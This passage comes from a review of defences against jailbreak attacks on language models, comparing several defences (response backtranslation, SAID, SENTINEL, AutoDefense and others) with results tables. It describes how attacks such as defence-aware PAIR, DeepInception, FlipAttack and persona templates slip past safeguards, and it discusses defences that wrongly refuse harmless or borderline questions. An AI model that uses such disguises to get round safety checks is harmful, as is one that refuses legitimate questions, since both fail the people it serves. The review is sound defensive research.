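The filter requires token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues used it only for Llama 2 and Vicuna and ran GPT-3.5 Turbo without it. The company that runs a closed model could use it internally. Panda-guard keeps the threshold of −2.0 but calculates the likelihood with B, the model that guesses the request, so it tests whether B, rather than M, was likely to write the answer. A threshold chosen for one model may not suit the other.

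### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, and used Vicuna-13B to infer the requests for all three. They used their 50 AdvBench requests and, for every attack except PAP, counted only a GPT-4 rating of 10 as a successful attack. The table gives defence success rates in per cent, so higher is better.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Self-check | Response backtranslation |
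|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 8 | 92 | 84 | 30 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4 | 24 | 30 | 12 | 96 |
| PAIR, prepared without the defence | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 70 | 78 | 66 | 88 |
| PAIR, prepared without the defence | Llama 2 | 64 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 98 |
| PAIR, prepared without the defence | Vicuna | 8 | 76 | 80 | 32 | 94 |
| PAIR, defence-aware | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 28 | 64 | 46 | 76 |
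| PAIR, defence-aware | Llama 2 | 64 | 82 | 54 | 68 | 94 |
| PAIR, defence-aware | Vicuna | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 56 |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 20 | 38 | 30 | 70 |

Response backtranslation helped most against AutoDAN prompts, which are long and readable. On Vicuna, these prompts usually survived both paraphrasing and the typing errors that SmoothLLM inserts, but the request could still be inferred from the model's answers. SmoothLLM voted over only three altered copies in this experiment, a weaker setting than the ten copies that Ji and colleagues used.

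Defence-aware PAIR revises each prompt after seeing how the whole defended system responds, and the fixed refusal R is supposed to make those responses less informative. Llama 2 lost little protection, but Vicuna's defence success rate fell from 94% to 56%, so the attack obtained harmful answers to 22 of the 50 requests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training. The defence can only block an answer if Vicuna refuses the inferred request, and an attacker can keep trying prompts to find an answer whose inferred request Vicuna will accept.

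Even so, 56% is far above the 2% to 6% that the other defences in the table achieved in that test. The paper's text gives their best result as 12%, which doesn't match the table. That figure probably comes from a defence reported only in an appendix, which places a demonstration before the user's prompt and had a 12% success rate.

This simple demonstration did better than response backtranslation in some tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It stopped 90% of PAP prompts, while backtranslation stopped 70%, and it stopped 80% of defence-aware PAIR attacks, while backtranslation stopped 76%. On Vicuna, the demonstration stopped only 22% of AutoDAN prompts, while backtranslation stopped 96%. The two defences act at different points, so a developer could combine them, though Wang and colleagues didn't test the combination.

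The PAP result also uses a different scoring rule. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score above 1 as a jailbreak, whereas the original PAP evaluation required a 5. The 70% is therefore a conservative figure for persuasion attacks and isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

Response backtranslation succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of ten fixed role-play and formatting templates on Vicuna. SmoothLLM and paraphrasing left the model less safe against one template, called "John", than it was with no defence. The paper doesn't explain why, but the rewriting may have made a clumsy template easier for the model to follow.

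The choice of B mattered little. With Vicuna as the target and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 or Vicuna as B, defence success rates were between 92% and 98% across GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. When Vicuna was both the target and B, the rate against AutoDAN was 92% in this comparison and 96% in the main experiment, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which model guesses best.

Other researchers still use the method for comparison. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) adapts the original code so that the target model also guesses the request. This removes the need for a second model, and Vicuna's results when it guessed the requests itself suggest that the change need not weaken protection much.

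### The cost to honest users

Response backtranslation never rewrites an answer, so users with harmless requests lose quality only when the system refuses by mistake. MT-Bench scores fell from 8.71 to 8.60 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 7.36 to 7.26 on Llama 2. Vicuna's score fell more, from 6.80 to 6.34, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect as small. Paraphrasing reduced Vicuna's score only to 6.69.

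If GPT-4 rates a needless refusal at about 1 out of 10, a drop of 0.46 would mean that roughly 8% of the answers, or about six of the 80 prompts, had turned into refusals. This estimate is rough because GPT-4's ratings also vary by chance.

MT-Bench probably understates the problem for borderline questions, because its prompts rarely sound dangerous. Borderline questions are particularly risky because B has to choose the most harmful possible request. An answer about how a lock works could fit a request from a hobbyist or a burglar, and B would have to choose the burglar's. A set like XSTest would show how often this happens, but the experiment didn't include one.

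The method also takes time. Wang and colleagues measured the average time per prompt with Vicuna-13B on one GPU, with answers of at most 300 tokens:

| Defence | Harmless prompt (seconds) | GCG prompt (seconds) | Defence success against GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 53.8 | 8% |
| Paraphrase | 45.4 | 31.7 | 84% |
| SmoothLLM, three copies | 128.1 | 88.2 | 92% |
| Response backtranslation | 86.9 | 78.2 | 98% |
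| Response backtranslation, second answer stopped after 20 tokens | 49.9 | 61.7 | 96% |

In the full version, M writes two complete answers to a harmless prompt, which roughly doubles the time. The second answer only has to show whether M refuses, and refusals usually begin in the first few words. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens reduced the extra time for harmless prompts from 109% to 20%.

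These totals don't show how much longer the user waits for the first words of an answer. An undefended chat model can display its answer almost at once, word by word as it writes, but this defence has to hold the answer back until the check is complete. Even with the faster version, the user would see nothing for 49.9 seconds on this hardware.

### Testing the intent before the model answers

Another option is to infer the request from the prompt, so that the target model doesn't have to write a harmful answer first. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the central test of response backtranslation, checking whether the target model refuses a plain version of the request, but runs it before the model answers.

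The target model first receives an instruction to state the user's core goal in one sentence and to ignore background stories, examples and formatting tricks. The instruction doesn't mention that the prompt might be harmful, which should reduce needless refusals. If a prompt is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it into segments and extracts an intent from each one. It then puts a short phrase, called a safety prefix, before each intent and sends the result to the target model, which writes at most 100 tokens in reply. A single refusal is enough to block the prompt:

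D = IsRefusal(M(π ⊕ s₁)) ∨ … ∨ IsRefusal(M(π ⊕ s_k))

Here s₁ to s_k are the extracted intents, π is the safety prefix, ⊕ joins two pieces of text and ∨ means "or". If the model refuses none of the intents, it answers the original prompt, so honest users get an answer to what they wrote, as they do with response backtranslation.

The prefix is meant to make refusals more likely. The researchers generated 50 candidates and, for each target model, chose the one that produced the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping answers to harmless requests above a minimum standard. On Guanaco, the neutral prefix "Can I" did well on both measures. A longer prefix that asked for an explanation led to far fewer refusals of harmful requests, and an irrelevant remark about feeling sad made the model worse at harmless tasks.

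This step partly addresses the problem that a purified prompt can't make a model safer than it already is on plain requests. If the prefix makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise accept, the defended system can be safer than the model normally is. The improvement comes from prompting the model to be more careful, not from recovering the request more accurately.

SAID's strict rule makes it more likely to wrongly refuse a harmless prompt as the number of intents increases. If the model wrongly refused 2% of harmless intents and the mistakes were independent, a harmless prompt with one intent would be refused 2% of the time and one with five intents almost 10% of the time. Long harmless documents would be most at risk because SAID splits them into several segments.

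Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested SAID against six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, SIJ and SAP30. DeepInception hides the request in nested fictional scenes, SIJ exploits the formatting that separates the turns of a chat, and SAP30 refines its prompts repeatedly. A GPT-based judge scored harm from 1 (safe) to 5. GPT-4.1 Mini scored the quality of answers to 800 ordinary prompts, also from 1 to 5.

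| Target model | Harm, no defence | Harm, paraphrase | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 2.73 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 2.30 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.55 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.67 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.39 |

SAID's scores were close to the minimum of 1 on three of the four models. Quality fell slightly on those three and more clearly on Guanaco. SAID increased the average time per generated token by between 4% and 34%, although this measure can understate a defence's overhead if the defence causes short refusals.

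When the researchers added the components one at a time on Guanaco, extracting the intent was enough to reduce harm from SAP30 and SIJ. DeepInception, which spreads its request over a long text, remained difficult to defend against until they also split long prompts into segments.

SAID's main weakness is that its intent extractor reads the attacker's text, so a prompt written to mislead the extractor could produce a harmless-looking summary. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed against the extraction step or the prefix. They also didn't compare SAID with response backtranslation, and all four of their target models are from the 2023 generation.

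Intention Analysis, an earlier defence, has the target model state the purpose of a prompt and then answer it in line with its safety rules. In the SAID experiments, it reduced the average harm score on Llama 2 to 1.00 but also lowered quality from 4.06 to 2.41. On Guanaco, the harm score was still 2.26, compared with 1.27 for SAID.

The target model can also be trained to make the inference itself. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), GPT-4.1 writes short analyses of the intent behind harmful and harmless prompts, and the target model learns to write one before it answers. For the harmful examples, GPT-4.1 is given the request that the jailbreak conceals. The researchers attach the same system message to every training example. Attaching it only to the examples with an intent analysis gave better protection but badly damaged the model's general usefulness. Unlike response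 backtranslation and SAID, this approach changes the model's weights, so only someone who can train the model can use it.

### Matching the prompt with the answer

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation as response backtranslation, that an answer tends to match what the attacker really wants. Its defence, SENTINEL, finds the parts of the prompt and answer that are closest in meaning, discards most of the rest and measures whether the target model's internal state marks what remains as harmful. Unlike backtranslation, it doesn't ask a model to put the request into words.

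SENTINEL first divides both texts into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. It represents each window by the average of the target model's internal states for those tokens. It then gives weights p to the prompt's windows and weights q to the answer's windows, with each set of weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them to minimise

pᵀ D_xy q − α (pᵀ D_xx p + qᵀ D_yy q)

D_xy contains the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term is small when the heavily weighted windows have similar meanings. D_xx and D_yy contain the distances between windows within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting these terms favors variety among the weighted windows. Otherwise, all the weight could end up on one closely matching pair. The researchers set α to 0.25.

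Each token's score is the average weight of the windows that contain it. SENTINEL makes five shortened texts by keeping only the tokens that score above each of five cut-offs, then selects two texts that differ in meaning. It runs the target model on both and measures how far the model's internal state points along a refusal direction, which it computes from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmless prompts, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal.

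The check runs after every ten tokens, up to ten times. This avoids the long wait for a complete answer, but checking ends after 100 tokens. An answer that became harmful only after that would apparently go unnoticed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested each attack on 300 cases from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. They also counted refusals of ordinary harmless prompts and of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts from OR-Bench. Each cell gives the rate in per cent, first without SENTINEL and then with it.

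| Target model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Ordinary prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 / 5.7 | 26.0 / 2.3 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 3.1 | 15.8 / 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7 / 0.7 | 18.3 / 1.7 | 3.7 / 0.7 | 0.8 / 3.1 | 7.4 / 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 90.0 / 4.0 | 67.0 / 2.0 | 90.3 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 1.6 | 1.7 / 24.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.7 / 6.0 | 67.3 / 7.3 | 84.7 / 2.7 | 0.5 / 2.1 | 5.3 / 20.8 |

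The protection is strong on all four models, including Mistral, which had very little of its own. The paper describes SENTINEL's over-refusal as low, which is fair for ordinary prompts. For borderline prompts, it is low only compared with some rival defences, such as one that refused 67.9% of them on Mistral. Refusing between a fifth and a third of harmless questions that sound risky would frustrate many people who ask about medicine, security or crime for good reasons.

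The study's results on one attack are direct evidence for inferring the prompt from the answer. The attack breaks the harmful request into fragments and asks the model to reassemble them, so the prompt never states the request openly, but the model's fluent answer reveals it. SENTINEL reduced the attack's success rate from 12–17% to 2–5%. The undefended rates were low because the models often failed to reassemble the request. A more capable model might reassemble it more often, which would make the attack more dangerous and the request easier to infer from the answer.

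The model's answer doesn't always match the request closely. The researchers measured how well the token scores picked out the words of the original request, with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. GCG and AutoDAN prompts scored close to 1. On prompts from GPT-Fuzz, which generates elaborate role-plays, the average was about 0.9 for Llama 2 and 0.75 for Vicuna. Vicuna tended to elaborate on the role-play and neglect the request, which made it harder to infer what the attacker wanted from its answers. SENTINEL still stopped most of these attacks, probably because the role-plays themselves contained harmful instructions.

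Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared SENTINEL with Intention Analysis on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. When Intention Analysis used separate turns for stating the intent and answering, AutoDAN succeeded 9.3% and 12.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% on both models under SENTINEL. Intention Analysis did slightly better against GCG. In one failure, the model followed an AutoDAN prompt's instructions and wrote the forbidden text instead of only stating the prompt's intention. SAID's extraction step could fail in the same way. The user wouldn't see that text, but the later checks would be based on a summary corrupted by the attack.

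The paper also tests an attack on SENTINEL, using Vicuna with full access to the model's internals. The attacker optimised 20 artificial token positions to make the model comply while scoring the words of the harmful request lower than the irrelevant words. When the attack required only an agreeable opening, the token scores located the request less accurately than chance, but the answers often drifted off topic and the attack succeeded in only 3.0% to 6.7% of cases. When the answer also had to stay on topic, the request became easy to find again and the success rate was 4.3% to 5.3%.

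That result supports the idea that a useful answer is hard to disguise, but the attacker targeted the step that finds the request and didn't directly try to lower the harm score that triggers the refusal. An attacker with the same access could attempt both, and the experiment doesn't show how well SENTINEL would work against that.

Each check took about 0.17 seconds for GCG prompts, which averaged 45 tokens, and 0.43 seconds for AutoDAN prompts, which averaged 1,478. A harmless prompt goes through all ten checks because nothing stops the answer early, so a long one could take about four extra seconds on the GPU used in the study. SENTINEL needs no additional training or second model, but it needs access to the target model's internal states. A business that uses a closed model through a text interface could use SAID, or response backtranslation without the filter, but not SENTINEL.

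## Dividing the work among several agents

A defensive panel uses separate agents to infer a request, judge an answer and rewrite a prompt. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions, though all the agents often run on the same underlying model. The usual argument for splitting the work is that a small model follows several short sets of instructions more reliably than one long set.

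These systems differ in what they do with the prompt. *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) infers the user's likely prompt from the target model's answer, but only to help a judge decide whether to block that answer. The target model never receives the inferred prompt. Two other systems replace the input, each using only one rewriting agent. LLAMOS, from *Large Language Model Sentinel* (Lin, Tanaka and Zhao, 2024), cleans the text that a classifier reads. VALOR, from *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), rewrites prompts for image generators.

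Cai, Shabihi and colleagues introduced AegisLLM, a panel that protects chat models, in 2025, and *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes another. Both have four roles, none of which is to rewrite the prompt. None of these five systems is a panel that purifies a chat prompt before the target model reads it, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well such a panel would work.

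### How AutoDefense judges an answer

AutoDefense starts once the target model has written its answer. An input agent places the answer in a template that contains the panel's goals and OpenAI's usage policy, which should remind the agents of their own safety training. Three agents then work in a fixed order:

1. The intention analyser describes what the answer seems intended to do.
2. The prompt analyser infers possible original prompts, without any jailbreak wording, that could have produced the answer.
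3. The judge reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid.

A coordinator calls on each agent in turn and reminds it of its role. An output agent then releases the answer unchanged or replaces it with a fixed refusal. In the two-agent version, one analyser does the first two steps. In the single-agent version, one model does all three steps in a single reply.

Zeng and colleagues withhold the user's prompt from all the agents because text that misled the target model could mislead the agents too. They also argue that jailbreak prompts consist mainly of instructions, so the target model's answer contains enough information to infer the request without including the misleading instructions. They expect the inferred prompts to trigger the agents' safety training as a plain request would.

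Response backtranslation, the single-model counterpart, sends its inferred request to the target model and checks for a refusal. The AutoDefense judge reads the inferred prompts instead of sending them to the target, so the panel can protect a target model that rarely refuses. The panel depends instead on the safety training of the model that runs the agents.

Withholding the prompt also discards useful information. Zeng and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a model trained to classify exchanges as safe or unsafe, on the same attacks. The attack success rate was 29.44% when Llama Guard received only the answers and 21.28% when it received the prompts as well.

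### One agent or three

The main experiment used 390 harmful questions from 13 categories. The researchers put each question into a jailbreak template that bans common refusal words and dictates an agreeable opening. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question five times, giving 1,950 answers. The agents ran on Llama-2-13B. GPT-4 then rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the answers that contained no obvious refusal, and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

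With no defence, the attack succeeded 55.74% of the time. A single agent reduced this to 9.44%, and three agents to 7.95%. For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 2.82% of the questions when asked without the template.

The first agent therefore cut the attack success rate by 46.3 percentage points, and the other two cut it by 1.5 more, or about 29 of the 1,950 answers. An earlier method, Self Defense, which also asks one model to check the answer, left it at 43.64%. Zeng and colleagues attribute their single agent's advantage to the analysis it performs before judging. If they are right, working through the steps matters far more than giving each step to a separate agent.

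The extra agents also make checks slower. On an H100 GPU, a check averaged 2.81 seconds with one agent and 6.95 seconds with three. Part of the difference is because the single agent tends to skip some of its reasoning, which the three-agent design is meant to prevent.

Llama-2-13B was a favourable choice of model for the agents. Zeng and colleagues tried eight other models, and also measured how often each panel blocked harmless answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. All figures are percentages.

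| Model running the agents | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | Harmless answers blocked, one agent | Harmless answers blocked, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44 | 13.95 | 4.44 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.87 | 3.13 | 17.16 | 37.32 |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.44 | 7.95 | 9.24 | 6.76 |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.69 | 6.05 | 3.00 | 13.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31 | 22.82 | 3.98 | 0.60 |
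| Mixtral-8x7B | 11.59 | 12.77 | 2.22 | 0.44 |
| Vicuna-7B | 13.33 | 22.31 | 37.84 | 2.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | 26.00 | 26.15 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31 | 23.59 | 2.40 | 1.64 |

Three agents let through more attacks than one on five of the nine models, although Zeng and colleagues say that results improve with more agents in most situations. Both error rates fell only on Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-33B. On the other seven models, one rate rose as the other fell, so dividing the work mostly made the panel stricter or more lenient. An operator can often get that effect with less computation by changing the judge's instructions.

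Vicuna's weak safety training also made it a poor choice for the agents. A panel of Vicuna-13B agents let through more than three times as many attacks as a panel of Llama-2-13B agents.

Some of the disputed cases aren't clearly harmful. In one example, the user asks which stocks to buy for the highest returns, and GPT-3.5 names five large technology companies. The single agent allowed this answer. The three agents blocked it on the grounds that giving investment advice without a licence is illegal, and the paper counts this as a success. A 1.5-point difference between configurations could partly reflect how strictly each one treats such questions.

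The strictest panel ran on Llama-2-7B and blocked more than a third of harmless answers. Zeng and colleagues added Llama Guard to it as a fourth agent. Llama Guard pairs the answer with each prompt that the prompt analyser inferred and classifies each pair. If it finds no unsafe pair, it reports to the judge that the answer is safe.

Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent cut the share of harmless answers blocked from 37.32% to 6.80%, but raised the attack success rate from 3.13% to 11.08%, which the paper describes as still low. Compared with the single Llama-2-7B agent, the four-agent panel let through about as many attacks (11.08% against 10.87%) and blocked far fewer harmless answers (6.80% against 17.16%). Llama Guard had been trained specifically to classify harm, while the other agents were copies of one general model with different instructions, which may be why adding it helped more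 than adding another copy.

### The replication by Wit and Pang

AutoDefense's main results come from one attack template. Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, repeated the test with that template and two more, BetterDan and JB, from a website that shares jailbreaks. JB asks the model for two replies, an ordinary one and one from a persona that ignores the rules. GPT-3.5 wrote 390 answers for each template, and panels of one, two and three agents, also running on GPT-3.5, judged them.

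The reference labels came from GPT-4.1, which classified each answer as harmful or not, given its prompt. By these labels, the attack success rates without a defense were 48.72% for the original template, 29.74% for BetterDan and 55.13% for JB.

Wit and Pang call harmless answers "positive", so their false positive is a harmful answer that the panel lets through, and their false negative is a harmless answer that it blocks. AutoDefense uses the two terms the other way round. The table gives the number of false positives and false negatives, with their shares of all harmful and all harmless answers, respectively, in brackets.

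| Template | Agents | Harmful answers let through (their false positives) | Harmless answers blocked (their false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 (2.6%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |
| Original | 2 | 36 (18.9%) | 7 (3.5%) |
| Original | 3 | 41 (21.6%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 (4.3%) | 200 of 274 (73.0%) |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 (25.0%) | 26 (9.5%) |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 (26.7%) | 3 (1.1%) |
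| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 (2.8%) | 110 of 175 (62.9%) |
| JB | 2 | 82 (38.1%) | 40 (22.9%) |
| JB | 3 | 139 (64.7%) | 19 (10.9%) |

Each additional agent made the panel more lenient on all three templates. Against JB, three agents let through almost two-thirds of the harmful answers. Zeng and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents had also become more lenient, so the two studies' results are consistent for this model.

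According to the paper's abstract, multi-agent systems resist jailbreaks better, "especially by reducing false negatives", but under the paper's own labels a false negative is a harmless answer that was blocked, so reducing them makes a system more useful but no safer. Precision, the share of released answers that were harmless, rises with the number of agents according to the text, but in the paper's figures it falls on every template, from 0.92 to 0.53 for JB.

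Three agents made the fewest errors of both kinds combined on BetterDan, with 34 against 205 for one agent. One agent made the fewest on the original template (32 against 43) and on JB (116 against 158). Wit and Pang also use a score that treats the two kinds of answer symmetrically. By that score, three agents did best on BetterDan, two on JB and one on the original. They point out that a deployed system needs one configuration for everything users send.

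The advantage on BetterDan may also matter less than it seems. All 390 questions were harmful, so the "harmless" answers are those in which the jailbreak failed, and many of them were probably refusals. The user loses nothing when one refusal replaces another. Wit and Pang didn't test ordinary prompts, so their figures don't measure how many useful answers each panel would have blocked.

The single agent in this study also had a simpler task. It judged the answer and explained its verdict without first analysing the intention or inferring a prompt. Going from one agent to two therefore changes the procedure as well as the number of agents. Going from two to three is a cleaner comparison because it mainly splits one analyser into two. This made little difference except on JB.

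JB's two-part answers help explain why that template did so well. The first part often refuses, and the second complies in the persona's voice. In several of the published errors, the panel treated the opening refusal as evidence that the whole answer was acceptable. Hiding the user's prompt from the agents doesn't prevent this mistake, because the template also controls the form of the answer, which the agents still see.

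Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may make the agents lose sight of the whole. Their examples suggest a more specific problem, that an early analysis giving the answer the benefit of the doubt can influence the judge, which then has two reassuring reports to read alongside the answer. In one example, the answer listed programming languages that people use to write malware. The three-agent system let it through, and its verdict repeated the intention analyser's view that the statement was factual and educational.

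The single agent also let that answer through. GPT-4.1 labelled it harmful, which is debatable for a list of common programming languages. It also gave a harmless label to an answer that named pornography websites, which Wit and Pang consider a mistake. Labels like these add noise to all the counts, but they probably can't account for the rise from 6 to 139 on JB.

Neither study compared one agent with several at the same level of strictness. That would mean adjusting the configurations until they all blocked the same share of harmless answers, then counting the attacks that got through. Without that comparison, it's hard to attribute any improvement to the division of labour itself.

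### Agents that rewrite the input

Lin and colleagues designed LLAMOS to protect language models that sort text into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An attacker might add a sad face to a favourable review so that the model labels it unfavourable. The defence agent rewrites the text before the model classifies it. It is instructed to keep the meaning, leave normal text alone and reverse any adversarial change. The suggested methods are to correct spelling, remove redundant symbols and alter as few characters as possible.

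The researchers tested LLAMOS on six standard language tasks with GPT-3.5 as the classifier. The attack chose the most effective of several small edits and succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one. LLAMOS cut the average attack success rate from about 42% to 13%, and from about 49% to 19% against a stronger version of the attack that had examples to learn from. On film reviews with Llama 2, it reduced the rate from 66.77% to 21.18% for the ordinary attack but only from 48.39% to 37.82% for the version with examples.

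Edits to whole sentences were the hardest to undo. With the stronger attack on Llama 2, accuracy after purification was 85.16% for character edits, 79.13% for word edits and 68.96% for sentence edits. The paper's text gives the sentence figure as 86.96%, which doesn't match its table, possibly because two digits were swapped.

The agent also missed some obvious edits until the researchers described them. With its original instructions, accuracy was 66.41% against the stronger form of an attack that adds stray characters to the end of a sentence, and it rose to 92.19% after the researchers added guidance about that attack. Changing a prompt takes much less work than retraining a model, but someone has to identify the attack first.

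Lin and colleagues then set the defence agent against an attack agent. The attacker was given the correct label and could change at most two letters of the purified sentence, and the defender purified the result again. Over five rounds, accuracy was between 83.59% and 96.09% after the defender's turn and between 28.13% and 56.25% after the attacker's. Neither side won, and the two agents sometimes produced the same pair of sentences again and again.

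Some of the attacker's edits changed what the sentence meant. In one round, the attacker turned "appreciate" into "depreciate", and the defender changed it back. In a separate example, an attack inserted "not" into a favourable review, and the purified text kept it. The defence agent had only the edited sentence, which a human reader would also call negative. A rewriter can remove what looks out of place, but it can't recover the original meaning when the edited sentence still reads naturally.

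LLAMOS wasn't tested on jailbreaks. Rewriting a film review succeeds if it restores the correct label, but rewriting a jailbreak prompt has to expose a request that the target model should refuse.

VALOR rewrites prompts for a third purpose, to turn an unsafe request into a safe one that the system can fulfil. It first checks the prompt in three ways. It looks for blocked words, compares the prompt with a list of unsafe phrases, and looks for combinations of a sensitive place and an unsuitable act, such as pole dancing in a parliament. For the last check, a sentence encoder f turns texts into lists of numbers, and VALOR flags the prompt p if

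max cos(f(p), f(l)) > τ and max cos(f(p), f(a)) > τ

where l ranges over the sensitive places, a ranges over the acts, cos measures similarity and τ is a threshold. Either half alone is acceptable.

A grammatical parser then checks for prohibitions. Image generators handle negation badly, so "naked running is forbidden" may produce an image of naked running. If VALOR finds a problem, a language model rewrites the prompt using one of three sets of instructions, which cover explicit content, violations of social values and misleading negation. If the resulting image still fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase asking for a safe, illustrated style and regenerates the image. A prompt that passes all the checks goes to the image generator unchanged.

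Zhao, Chen and colleagues call VALOR agentic, but a single model does all the rewriting, and the roles exist only in its instructions. They tested it with four small language models and four image generators, on prompts from four collections of attacks. With Llama-3.2-3B as the rewriter, the share of safe images rose from 67.9% to 90.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 78.7% to 92.0% on Stable Diffusion XL, from 72.2% to 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 93.7% to 98.7% on PixArt-α. The collections are older than VALOR, so nobody had developed these prompts against it.

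These results don't carry over easily to chat. A user may still want a picture without the nudity, but removing the harm from a request for weapon instructions turns it into a different question, and the user who gets an answer may not realise that the system changed the request.

VALOR's selective approach would suit chat better. It resembles Jain and colleagues' proposal to paraphrase only suspicious prompts. In a panel, one agent could detect these prompts and another could rewrite them.

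### Panels that learn from failures

The AutoDefense agents' instructions stay the same no matter how many attacks succeed. AegisLLM and the framework by Hu and Hooi are designed to improve without changing the models' weights.

AegisLLM divides the work among four agents, an orchestrator, a deflector, a responder and an evaluator. Cai and colleagues improve it with automated prompt optimisation, in which software such as DSPy searches for better instructions for the agents. They report that adding roles and optimising the instructions both make the system substantially more robust without making it less useful.

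Hu and Hooi's framework keeps its agents' instructions fixed but builds up a list of rules about how attacks work. Each rule consists of a label, a description of how the attack disguises the request, and an instruction to refuse. One rule might be to refuse harmful step-by-step instructions when the request uses layers of fictional characters. Such a rule leaves out the subject of the request, so a rule the system learns from a question about hacking can also stop a question about weapons in the same disguise.

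Each prompt passes through these steps:

1. The rule-triggering agent labels the form of the prompt. It can choose a known type of disguise, "other" or "benign", and it retrieves at most two matching rules.
2. The policy agent reads the rules and decides whether to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it firmly.
3. The response agent answers the original prompt under a system instruction that carries out this decision.
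4. The reflection agent scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the prompt wasn't labelled benign, it writes a new rule.

The system discards duplicate rules and keeps at most four per label. The target model still receives the attacker's full wording, so the framework is closer to a safety reminder than to purification, although the reminder depends on how the attacker disguises the request.

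The published algorithm has two gaps. First, it returns the answer to the user even when the reflection agent has just scored it as harmful, although that score could be used to block it. The first attack of each kind therefore succeeds, and a rule applies only to later ones. Second, the algorithm never writes a rule for a prompt labelled benign, so an attack that reads like an ordinary request could succeed repeatedly.

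Hu and Hooi tested the framework on AdvBench requests with DeepInception and three other attacks. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a coding task, ReNeLLM rewords it and places it in another scenario, and FlipAttack reverses the text. They also ran AutoDefense against the same attacks, on newer models than its original paper used. Each cell shows the attack success rate in per cent with no defence, with AutoDefense and with the rule memory. GPT-4o Mini judged the answers, and a score of 7 out of 10 counted as a success.

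| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 14.6 / 8.3 / 3.5 | 28.0 / 18.2 / 3.1 | 25.7 / 5.1 / 0.1 |
| CodeChameleon | 57.0 / 18.3 / 1.4 | 58.0 / 15.6 / 1.9 | 5.1 / 3.3 / 0.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 27.0 / 10.2 / 1.1 | 20.7 / 9.5 / 0.8 | 28.5 / 4.0 / 0.1 |
| FlipAttack | 30.4 / 18.0 / 0.4 | 45.0 / 16.8 / 0.2 | 10.3 / 8.5 / 0.1 |

All three models refused every request in its plain form, yet ReNeLLM succeeded more than a quarter of the time against the undefended Gemini model. Purification should help most when a model refuses the plain request but answers a disguised version of it. AutoDefense reduced the success rate in all twelve cases, but by very different amounts. On Gemini, it stopped 86% of the successful ReNeLLM attacks but only 17% of the successful FlipAttack ones.

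The rule memory did much better, but the test favored it. Hu and Hooi started each run with an empty memory and sent only prompts that used the same attack, so one good rule could cover all the later prompts. The attack's success rate on Gemini fell almost to zero after the first batch of 20. Real traffic mixes many kinds of attack with ordinary requests, and the agent would have to tell them apart.

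Some of the lowest figures are also hard to interpret. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a single success gives a rate of 0.19%, and a rate of 0.1% can't come from one run. The researchers may have averaged several runs, but they don't say so.

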